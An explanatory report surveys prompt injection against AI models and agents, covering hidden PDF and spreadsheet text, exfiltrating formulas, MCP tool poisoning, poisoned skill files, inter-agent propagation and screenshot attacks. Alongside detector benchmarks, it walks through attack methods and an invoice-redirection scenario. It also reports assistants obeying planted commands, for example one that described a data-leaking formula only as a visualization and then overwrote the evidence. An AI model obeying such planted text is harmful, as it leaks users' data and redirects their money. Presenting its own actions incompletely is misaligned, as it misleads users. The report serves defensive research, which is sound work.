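Software can look for the mismatch between the page and the extracted text that this attack depends on. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble a list of typical planted commands. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear, reads the image with OCR and checks which words are missing. If the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage, the tool reports a hidden command. The same method works for white text, covered text and altered fonts.

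PhantomLint found the hidden commands in all 26 test files that Murray made and in all 113 real documents he collected. It correctly ignored six documents whose commands were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%, and no correct ones. The detection rate probably overstates how well the tool works, because Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for phrases similar to those on the tool's list. PhantomLint would also miss a hidden account number, because it doesn't resemble a command. The tool took about 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

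*Content masking attacks against information-based services* (Liu, Lu and colleagues), a patent from the same group as *PDF Mirage*, describes a check for altered fonts that takes less computation than reading whole pages with OCR. The check draws a character from the font embedded in the file, reads the drawing with OCR and compares the result with the character's code. It can't detect white text in an unaltered font.

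Other tools skip OCR and look for suspicious structures in the file. Liu and Ming's scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the pages and reading them with OCR took more than 20. It recognised all 25 of their methods, but they had written its rules to detect them. It also reported high-confidence font problems in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, because ordinary PDFs often contain incomplete font information.

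### The CrackedPDFs benchmark

A detector trained on artificial attacks may learn quirks of the program that made them and still score well. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is a benchmark designed to expose this problem. It was released in July 2026 and contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 one-page documents, including memos, forms and invoices. Hidden commands appear in 9,774 of the PDFs. The other 19,548 are clean originals and matched controls, which are harmless variants made from the same documents as the attacks. The researchers varied the position, size, colour and drawing mode of the hidden text. They also kept all versions of a document in the same part of the data, so that no detector was trained on one version and tested on another.

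Their best detector combined features of the file's structure, such as off-page or invisible text, with the extracted text. Before training, they removed the markers that their own software had added to the planted commands. On 2,919 test files, the detector found 971 of 973 attacks and raised 78 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was therefore 971 / 1,049 = 0.926, and its recall, the share of attacks it found, was 971 / 973 = 0.998. The F1 score combines the two:

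F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.960

| Detector | Information used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined detector | Structure and text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees | Structure | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | Hand-written rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for planted commands | Extracted text | 0.390 |
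| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000, but failed the shortcut audit |

PromptGuard found only 25.2% of the attacks. It received just the extracted text, which no longer showed that a passage had been invisible on the page. The word-frequency model scored perfectly on the same kind of input, but the audit showed that it relied partly on markers and stock phrases that Thienpreecha and Subramanian's software had put in the attacks and that an attacker would not use. The test scores alone would have made the least trustworthy detector look the best.

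The combined detector passed the audit for these markers. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained it, its F1 score fell to 0.500, which suggests that it had not benefited from an accidental leak in the data. It also scored the attack higher than the matched control in all 973 pairs. On the pairs alone, it classified 95.9% of files correctly, which implies that at least 77 of its 78 false alarms were matched controls, which closely resemble attacks, rather than clean originals.

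Those clean originals were also artificial, so the false-alarm rate in a real mailbox is unknown. At the test's overall rate of 4%, an office that received 10,000 PDFs, ten of them attacks, would have to check about 400 harmless files to catch the ten.

The detector also did poorly on some kinds of attack that the researchers left out of its training. For commands spelled by the first letters of words or lines, it scored the attack above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results do not show how the detector would perform on real-world PDFs, scanned documents or attacks designed to evade it. The benchmark supports the narrower conclusion that a filter should examine the file before a parser reduces it to plain text.

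### Reading only the rendered page

The obvious remedy is to give the model only an image of each page. Text that the viewer doesn't draw is then absent, and an altered font no longer matters. In Li's tests on Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models, two models that answered from the extracted text alone were misled in every trial, but Grok 4.6, which also had the rendered document examined as an image, never was.

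Cost discourages companies from converting every file to page images for a model to read. Li estimates that extracting the text is about a hundred times cheaper. Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 of their methods in PDFs of 1, 40 and 80 pages, apparently because it read page images. In a 120-page PDF with the attack on the last page, 21 methods worked. The service had apparently switched to extracted text, and it did not notify the user.

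Some hidden text, such as the near-invisible lettering described in the previous section, remains in the image. Murray's OCR software could read such letters, so he had to blur low-contrast areas before the comparison would reveal them as hidden. Perturbations and shrinking attacks also work through the image, so removing the extracted text does not stop them.

Page images also leave out useful information, such as a link's destination or alternative text that may explain a chart the model would otherwise misread. Extracted text lets software search a long contract and keep the cells of a table in order.

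For Office files, Li's defence, Prism, keeps much of this structure. The Office file standard defines most of what a person should see, so Prism reads the file directly to work out which text is visible, which takes about half a millisecond. It draws the page only where the position of text matters, which takes about 12 seconds. On 28 further attack files, three models got all 84 answers wrong with ordinary extracted text and none wrong with Prism's. However, Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and the part of Prism that reads the file directly missed text half a point high.

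Even a rendered page does not always settle what a document means. In one of Li's examples, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid", and a separate text box contains the word "not". Depending on where a program places the box, the reader may see a sentence saying that the contract is valid or one saying that it is not. In such cases, Prism compares the output of two rendering programs and reports the passage as ambiguous if the results differ.

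## How can tables and spreadsheets mislead a model?

A number in a table means little without its column header, row label and unit. A spreadsheet keeps some of this information outside the cells, and the software that passes the table to a model may lose it. An attacker can exploit this by changing a figure or unit that the model's calculation depends on. Attackers can also plant commands in cells, and some of these lead the model to write a formula that sends private data out of the workbook.

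### How a table reaches a model

Suppose a buyer needs 1,000 units of a part and keeps four suppliers' offers in a spreadsheet.

| Row | Supplier | Price per unit | Units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alder | €4.20 | 1,000 | €4,200 |
| 3 | Birch | €4.10 | 1,000 | €4,100 |
| 4 (hidden) | Cedar | €3.90 | 1,000 | €3,900 |
| 5 | Dogwood | $4.60 | 1,000 | $4,600 |

The buyer hid Cedar's row after Cedar withdrew its offer. According to a comment attached to Dogwood's price, delivery costs another $200. The price cells contain plain numbers such as 4.2 and 4.6, and the currency signs come from each cell's number format, which controls how the program displays a value. The totals are formulas. At €0.86 to the dollar, Dogwood's offer costs 4,800 × 0.86 = €4,128 with delivery, so Birch is the cheapest at €4,100.

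The simplest way to give a model this table is to flatten it, which means writing out the cells row by row as text. If the software copies only the stored values, the model receives 3,900 for Cedar and 4,600 for Dogwood, with no currency and no sign that Cedar's row was hidden. It would probably choose Cedar. A picture of the sheet shows the dollar sign but leaves out Cedar's hidden row and the text of a closed comment. Dogwood then seems to cost 4,600 × 0.86 = €3,956, and a model that calculates correctly would choose it.

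An agent can also write a program that opens the file. The program can read everything needed to find that Birch is cheapest, but the model receives only what the program prints.

| Part of the spreadsheet | Flattened text | Picture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rows | Usually included, but not marked as hidden | Absent | Included, and marked if the program checks |
| Hidden sheets | Included if the software exports every sheet | Absent | Available |
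| Comments | Usually dropped | Absent unless open on screen | Available if the program reads them |
| Number formats | Often dropped | Visible in the displayed values | Available if the program reads them |
| Formulas | Usually replaced by their results | Results only | Either formulas or stored results |

A spreadsheet file stores a formula and its last calculated result separately. If other software changes the file without recalculating it, a program that reads the stored results may get values that differ from what the formulas would now produce.

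*A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes another weakness of flattening. A model asked for the cell in row 3, column 4 of a table may return the wrong value, because it doesn't count separators reliably. Cheng's company sells a spreadsheet assistant that first sends the model a summary containing the headers, the type of data in each column, any formula repeated down a column, and a few values from the column's top and bottom. For a table of four suppliers, the summary would include nearly everything. In Cheng's example of 909 sales records, it includes only the first two and last two values of each column, so it would omit a false price in the middle, though the model can then ask for more data. A number typed over one of the formulas should be easier to spot, because the summary separately lists cells that break a pattern.

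### How layout affects the answer

The order of a table's rows and columns usually carries no information, but flattening the table into text turns that order into word order, which affects a language model. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *The Power of Order*. They removed questions that depend on order, such as those about the last row, then rearranged the tables without changing any cell.

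A table with eight rows of data and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, possible arrangements, so trying them all is impractical. If T is the table, Q the question and A the correct answer, the attack looks for a row order R and a column order C that

maximise −log P(A | RTC, Q)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The attack first lets each row or column occupy several positions at once, with weights that add up to 1. This makes it possible to compute a gradient, as for image perturbations, and adjust the weights gradually. At the end, the attack converts the weights to the nearest real arrangement.

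Qwen2.5-14B, the best of the open models tested, scored 0.47 out of 1 on one set of questions with the original tables. Its score fell to 0.33 when the researchers shuffled the tables at random and to 0.26 when they used the computed arrangements. Random shuffling alone caused two thirds of the loss, so this is as much a problem of reliability as of security. The attack needs the model's internal parameters, and its main version also needs the correct answer. Dong and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose weaknesses, not as an attack that would work everywhere.

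More recent models also struggle when a table contains errors. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 506 damaged tables. Each table contained one type of error that scanning, copying or typing could cause, such as a letter in place of a digit or a column shifted downwards. They chose errors that affected the calculation but that a person could recognise and correct, so the original answer remained the right one. By contrast, an earlier benchmark, RobuT (2023), altered rows and columns without changing the table's meaning.

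| How the model received the table | Claude Opus 4.6, clean | Claude Opus 4.6, damaged | GPT-5.4, clean | GPT-5.4, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.0% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 60.9% |
| Text, with code available | 87.6% | 78.9% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| File to open with code | 88.3% | 75.1% | 84.0% | 64.6% |
| Picture | 85.9% | 63.1% | 70.4% | 58.3% |
| Picture, with code available | 87.4% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 65.7% |

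Code helped both models, and accuracy on damaged tables was lowest with pictures and no code. The models often overlooked an error or discarded the affected entries instead of repairing them. With text and code, Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly when a row had moved sideways, but only 52.5% of them when part of the table had moved up or down relative to the rest. A general warning about damaged tables raised its overall accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5%.

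These errors left clues, such as a medically impossible blood pressure reading. An attacker would try to avoid such clues, so the results probably understate how easily a deliberate change could mislead the same models.

### Commands in cells and database rows

Any cell that accepts text can hold a command for the model. An attacker can hide the command in white text, as in a PDF, or put it on a hidden sheet. Software that extracts stored values may still pass it to the model along with the other data.

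A database row can carry a command in the same way. For example, a supplier could type one into the company-name field of a registration form, and an agent could later look up the record. The parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection don't stop this, because they store the supplier's text unchanged for the agent to read.

Recent models can recognise some of these commands. In ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026), a software developer asked Claude to choose the cheapest of three invented cloud-hosting offers, each in its own Excel file. The file with the most expensive offer contained hidden text citing a fictitious pricing law that made the other two look more expensive. The text appeared in hidden cells, on an extra sheet and in passages that imitated system messages. Claude Sonnet 5, set to a low level of reasoning, ignored all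 of it, chose the cheapest offer and warned the user.

### False values, units and headers

The developer then tried a false-content attack, converting the expensive offer's prices to dollars at the correct rate so that the visible figures were accurate. A cell with white text on a white background gave the exchange rate as €0.68 to the dollar, although the real rate was €0.86. Claude Sonnet 5 used the false rate and chose the expensive offer, as did Claude Opus 5 at its highest level of reasoning.

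The four-supplier table shows how much such a change could be worth. With the false rate, Dogwood's offer seems to cost

4,800 × 0.68 = €3,264

which is well below Birch's €4,100. The multiplication is correct, so checking the model's arithmetic would reveal nothing. Dogwood could even raise its price including delivery to $6,029 before it stopped looking cheapest:

4,100 / 0.68 = $6,029, and 6,029 × 0.86 = €5,185

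The buyer would then pay about 26% more than Birch charges.

A model needs a current exchange rate to compare the offers, and its training can't supply one, so a rate in the file saves it a web search. The test request made the error harder to notice by allowing only supplier names and prices in the answer. Sonnet usually kept to that format, but Opus usually added a note giving the exchange rate it had used, which a careful reader could check.

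The developer also asked both models to check the files for planted instructions before comparing the offers. Sonnet flagged nothing, while Opus flagged the white text. When the developer put the same false rate in ordinary dark text, below the part of the cell that Excel displays, Opus didn't flag it either. ShiftMag doesn't report how often the attack succeeded, so the test shows only that it can work against these models.

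Altered headers and units can have the same effect. If the extracted header for Dogwood's price is "per 10 units" instead of "per unit", a correct calculation gives $460 for the order instead of $4,600. A difference that large might raise suspicion, but a change from net to gross weight, or from one year to the next, could go unnoticed. The errors that Dutta and colleagues tested included labels that didn't match their values. Given text and code, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 75% of the questions involving this error, and GPT-5.4 answered 53%.

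Asking a model to check a workbook for errors offers limited protection. In *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), a test of business spreadsheet tasks, financial experts put mistakes such as double counting and wrong cell references into 100 workbooks averaging 21 sheets each. Models had to repair the workbooks without being told where the mistakes were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, fully repaired 12. A full repair required every cell to match the experts' version, but even by a looser measure the model corrected only about half of the cells that needed changing. The experts weren't trying to hide fraud, so the test measures how well models find errors in general, not how well they resist an attacker.

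### Formulas, links and scripts that carry data out

Some spreadsheet formulas load a picture from a web address. To request the picture, the spreadsheet program sends the whole address, including any data at the end, to the server that hosts the picture. If an assistant writes such a formula with private figures in the address, the server's owner receives them as soon as the program calculates the cell, even if nobody clicks anything.

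PromptArmor's *CellShock* demonstrated an attack in November 2025 on Claude for Excel, an assistant built into the spreadsheet program. PromptArmor monitors the AI products its customers buy. In the demonstration, a user copied industry growth figures from an outside source into a workbook containing a confidential financial model. Text hidden among the figures described a fictitious tool for drawing charts. When the user asked for a visual comparison, Claude wrote a formula that sent a summary of the confidential figures to the attacker's server.

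Claude asked for permission, but it described the change only as adding a visualization and didn't show the formula. Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to the internet, but no warning appeared because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that the formula had failed and replaced it with an ordinary chart. This overwrote the evidence after the formula had already sent the data out.

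Anthropic added a warning that displays formulas able to contact outside servers. When PromptArmor tested an early version, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't show invisible characters, which could still carry data. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted the attack much better, but the attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes the same weakness in a spreadsheet agent from Ramp, a finance software company. The agent could insert formulas without asking the user. PromptArmor reported the problem on 19 February 2026, and Ramp told PromptArmor on 16 March that it had fixed the problem.

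Commands hidden in a spreadsheet can also make an assistant leak data through a diagram. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (October 2025) reported a flaw that security researcher Adam Logue had found in Microsoft's office assistant. Logue hid commands in white text across several sheets of an Excel file and asked Copilot to summarise it. According to a summary of his work on daily.dev, the commands made Copilot fetch recent emails, encode them and put them in a link behind a fake login button. The button was part of a diagram written in Mermaid, a text notation that software turns into drawings. Clicking it sent the emails to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw by making such diagrams non-interactive.

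PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published on 27 May 2026, describes the most serious demonstration. White text in an imported sheet led OpenAI's assistant to run an outside script with the permissions the user had given the assistant. The script copied the open workbook and others it found links to, 12 in total. The attack worked even when the user had switched off automatic edits, and the assistant's stop button didn't halt the script once it was running.

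A member of OpenAI's security team replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the company had removed the model's ability to generate code in Apps Script, Google's scripting language for its office programs. Another commenter pointed out that the user in the demonstration had asked the model to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. This made the attack easier, because the user was telling the model to treat the sheet's text as instructions. A user might plausibly ask the same thing when a colleague or supplier sends a template.

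The vendors' fixes confirm that these weaknesses existed. But none of the demonstrations gives a success rate, so they are weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed than the repeated trials on PDFs.

An ordinary software flaw can also let an attacker use an assistant to send data out. stack.watch's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that Microsoft published in March 2026 and classifies it as cross-site scripting, in which a program puts an outsider's input into a web page without first making it safe. According to Microsoft's advisory, as copied in the vulnerability database GCVE, an attacker could make Copilot's Agent mode send data out without a click. Sophos, a security company, listed the flaw among the month's critical ones. Since the weakness was in Excel's code, training the model to ignore planted commands would not necessarily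 have prevented a leak.

PromptArmor recommends that administrators restrict formulas and other content that can contact outside servers. Anthropic goes further and tells customers to use Claude in Excel only with trusted spreadsheets, not with downloaded templates, imported data or files from vendors. A buyer who followed that advice couldn't use the assistant to compare price lists from suppliers.

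## How do tools turn a misread input into a harmful action?

When a model misreads a file, the harm depends on what its tools can do. An attacker who misleads the model can use every permission the company gave the agent for legitimate work.

### The invoice attack, step by step

Suppose a criminal takes over a supplier's email account and sends the accounts-payable clerk a PDF invoice for €8,400. The page looks normal and shows the supplier's real bank details. The PDF also contains text that the viewer doesn't display but the parser extracts. This hidden text contains a notice that the supplier has changed banks, the number of an account the criminal controls, and a request to update the supplier register before payment. The clerk asks the agent to process the invoice.

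| Step | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the supplier | The register returns the supplier's real account number |
| 2 | Edits the bank details | The criminal's account number replaces the real one |
| 3 | Schedules the payment | The payment system takes the account number from the register |
| 4 | Emails a confirmation | The criminal reads the payment date in the supplier's mailbox |
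| 5 | Reports to the clerk | The clerk reads that the invoice is ready for payment on Friday |

The agent makes calls like these in its ordinary work because suppliers do change banks. The second step does the damage because the payment and the register then both contain the criminal's number, so a check that compares them finds no difference. The report to the clerk is accurate but leaves out the change of account. Later payments to the same supplier will also go to the criminal until someone notices, probably when the real supplier asks for its money.

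*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a hypothetical attack that is almost the same and adds that staff can't be relied on to check the details of every invoice. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a simpler version as a test case, in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill containing planted text meant to redirect the payment.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent call a different tool from attacks that change the values it passes to the right tool. In an example of the second kind, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction among the transaction records changes the total, so the agent sends the colleague the wrong amount. The invoice attack combines both methods. The criminal adds a call that the clerk didn't request, and the clerk's payment to the supplier then goes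 to the wrong account. If the company's approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the clerk will see nothing unusual.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the user has authorised in cryptographically signed mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the signatures protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produces the mandate. A valid payment can therefore still be one the user didn't want.

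### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a similar weakness the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

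Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to keep the two apart. The code that wrote debugging information was correct at first and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that only summarises invoices can't redirect a payment itself, but it can once someone adds a tool for editing bank details, even if the model stays the same.

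Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only the customer's authority to write the debugging information. This works if a program can track whose authority applies to each action, but a model can't reliably separate the clerk's request from the criminal's text. In his article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore described prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to the news site The Record, the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models.

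### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. The untrusted content delivers the attacker's command, and the outside connection lets the agent send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

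Removing an agent's email tool doesn't necessarily stop it from leaking data, because any web request can carry data in its address, as the pictures and links in the spreadsheet attacks did. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such weaknesses, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had the EchoLeak flaw. Vendors fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. But users who combine tools from different makers can create all three conditions themselves, and no single vendor can prevent the resulting theft.

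A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the official tool that connects AI agents to GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. With it, an agent could read public issues (reports that an attacker can file), read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposals to change code). An attacker could plant a command in an issue and receive private data through a pull request.

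In another post that year, Willison described a demonstration by PromptArmor on Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent. A web page offering an integration guide contained a command in one-pixel type. After reading it, Gemini collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a second agent visit a malicious site in a browser.

Willison's three conditions concern data theft, and an attacker can do other harm without meeting all of them. The invoice attack requires only untrusted content and a tool that can redirect money. A company could still lose the payment even if it cut the agent off from email and the web.

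### Tools as channels into the context

Tools also bring text into the context. As the first section explained, a lookup in the supplier register can return words that a supplier wrote. A tool's description reaches the model before the agent has called any tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, the server supplies the names and descriptions of its tools, which the software puts in the model's context.

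In a tool poisoning attack, the attacker plants a command in one of these descriptions. The command can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool. For example, a company might connect its invoice agent to a free currency converter whose description contains a false rule about which account should receive payments. The agent could apply the rule when it next pays a supplier, using the company's own payment tool.

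In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this attack with 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned description to each test and counted the attack as successful when the model called a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

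Attacks that changed a value in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The two methods that made the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7% and 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed value is harder to detect because the call still matches the user's request, as the payment does in the invoice attack.

Models seldom refused the planted commands as dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%, and most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the command. Switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wording also mattered, since commands that the researchers took from a benchmark for tool results almost never worked in tool descriptions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

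### Skill files and stored memory

Developers also give agents skill files, which are written procedures for particular jobs. These files often use Markdown, a simple text format that software displays as a formatted page. An attacker can hide a command in a comment, which doesn't appear on the formatted page but remains in the text the model receives. Hidden text in a PDF creates the same mismatch, but people expect a skill file to contain instructions.

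In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added such a comment to a harmless skill file for formatting code. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air then proposed actions such as reading credential files or listing environment variables, which often contain passwords. Neither model did so with the clean file. When the researchers added a warning to treat skill files as untrusted, both models stopped and reported the hidden text. The study gives a single yes-or-no result for each model and condition, and it counted tools that the models named, not actions that they completed. It therefore shows that a hidden comment can lead a model to propose harmful actions, but doesn't measure how often the attack works.

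Some agents save notes for later sessions, and an attacker who plants text in this memory can influence work long after the original file is gone. If the invoice agent saved a false account number for a supplier, it could use that number next month while processing a clean invoice. Evidence for this route is limited. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that planted triggers in agents' long-term memory or in the databases they search, but does not test the route itself.

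### Messages between agents

Companies can also divide a job among several agents, with an orchestrator that assigns tasks and combines the results. An agent that has followed a planted command can then pass its effects to the others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a compliance agent that receives a tool result containing a command to approve every request. The agent sends its approval to the orchestrator, which trusts it and passes it on without another check. In an invoice system of this kind, the agent that makes payments might receive the approval without the text that caused it.

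Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents to analyse financial filings. An orchestrator coordinated the other five, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tested 14 attack methods, each with 50 planted texts, and counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted role.

| Route | Example | Success rate |
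|---|---|---|
| Tool results and descriptions | A command in a document that the retrieval agent reads | 43% |
| Messages between agents | A command in one agent's reply to another | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | Output that makes the orchestrator send a task to the wrong agent | 28% |
| User input | Text that imitates a system message | 19% |

Documents with planted commands succeeded most often, in 48% of attempts. Commands in one agent's reply to another succeeded in 36%, but the attacker must already have compromised the first agent. If the 36% excludes that first compromise and the two steps are independent, an attacker who started with a document would complete both in about 17% of attempts (0.48 × 0.36).

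These rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical system. Paul and Nandy ran each method on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old, and reported only the highest of the three results. They also revised planted texts that failed in early rounds. But a determined attacker would do the same, and Paul and Nandy warn that attacks adapted to a particular system might succeed more often.

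Agents that accept spoken requests can also be attacked through sound. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed spoken commands into computer-generated speech that stood in for a user's requests. In a simulated environment, their attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, without access to the model's parameters.

### Agents that work from screenshots

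Some agents operate a computer much as a person does. Software sends the model a screenshot, and the model writes an action, such as clicking at a given position or typing a line of text. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This lets the agent use programs it has no dedicated tool for, but everything on the screen enters its context, including advertisements, messages and the desktop background.

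The simplest attack is to put a command on the screen in plain words. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program. Pop-ups, chat messages and emails on these pages contained commands for the agent, such as uploading or deleting private files. A person watching the screen could usually have spotted the text, but the study assumed that the user had left the agent to work alone. The attacker didn't need access to the model or knowledge of the user's request.

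The researchers tested eight agents, some confined to a web browser and others with full access to a computer. The table shows how often each of four of them completed the attacker's task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser only, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
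| Full computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Full computer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the shopping, travel and news pages when it ran in Anthropic's computer-control software. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the software's defences, but the two kinds of agent were tested on different cases, so their results are not strictly comparable.

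Those defences appear to have helped less with email, where the two full-computer agents recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks, probably because a command in an email can resemble the work the user has requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user asked only for a summary. The invoice agent's work is closer to replying to emails, because the clerk expects it to update records and make payments.

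### Images that produce an exact command

An attacker can also hide the command in a perturbation. Aichberger and colleagues altered an image that covered about one-seventh of the screen, either as part of a desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. They computed the changes with gradients, as in the image attacks described earlier, but aimed to make the model write a particular program, which the agent's software would then run. One of the two programs exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

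The agents used open Llama 3.2 Vision models to control Windows. An image computed for one request and one screenshot failed on every new screenshot. The researchers then computed images on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. On new requests and screenshots, these images worked every time when the model always chose its most probable next token, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled its output at random. When the agent first had to navigate to the social media page, success on new screenshots fell to 67% for one program and 42% for the other, even without random sampling.

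These attacks required the model's weights (its internal parameters). An image computed on three versions of Llama 3.2 worked on all three but failed on a fourth that the researchers had not used to compute it. Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly found that images built to force a response from one model rarely work on another.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how often such an image causes actual damage. The attacker controlled a 700 by 500 pixel area at a fixed position on a web page and could change colour values by up to about 32 out of 255, twice the limit in most of the earlier perturbation studies. The researchers computed images for five open models, using each model's own weights. The commands included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a network service. In 600 trials, the researchers recorded whether the model wrote the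 command, whether the agent's software accepted it as an action, and whether the computer changed as the attacker intended.

| Model | Wrote the command | Software accepted it | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
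| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS wrote the command every time but never caused the intended damage because it clicked in the wrong places and repeated actions. A more capable agent with the same weakness might succeed. Aichberger and colleagues counted a success when the model's output matched the target program exactly, so their rates are more comparable to the 84.5% in this table than to the 20.3%.

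The image's position also mattered. In a separate test, the image worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 after Liu and colleagues moved it. An attacker would need to predict both which model the agent uses and where the image will appear on the victim's screen.

The visible commands in *VPI-Bench* are therefore a more immediate concern than these images for a company whose agent uses a closed model. A company that runs an open model has less protection, because an attacker can download the same weights and use them to compute such an image.

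In one successful AgentHijack trial, the user had given the agent a task related to installing a program called tmux. The agent opened a terminal and ran the attacker's command, which copied a file to a directory the attacker had chosen. It then returned to the installation. A user who checked only whether the agent had done its assigned work could have missed the attack.

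## What has happened in courts, hiring, peer review, medicine and office work?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in tests, but people have hidden text for AI systems in real court filings, résumés, academic manuscripts and web pages. Some of these attempts never reached a model. Security researchers have also demonstrated flaws in commercial products by attacking them. None of the incidents below provides evidence that anyone lost money, data, a job or a case because a model accepted planted content.

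### The Connecticut filing

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott asked the Connecticut Superior Court for a default ruling against the New York Bariatric Group, which he was suing without a lawyer. His motion contained tiny white text at the top and bottom. The type was 4 points according to the law firm Jones Walker's comparison of cases on Mondaq, but 3 points according to Koebler (2026), *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The text told any AI model reviewing the document to produce output that agreed with it, and to treat a clerk's earlier denial of another request as an error.

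The court, not software, found the hidden text after noticing that two of Elliott's filings had more blank space than his others and looking more closely. Judge Walter Spader ordered him to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text again. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one filed on the morning of his hearing. These messages were jokes and a link to a cartoon clip, not commands.

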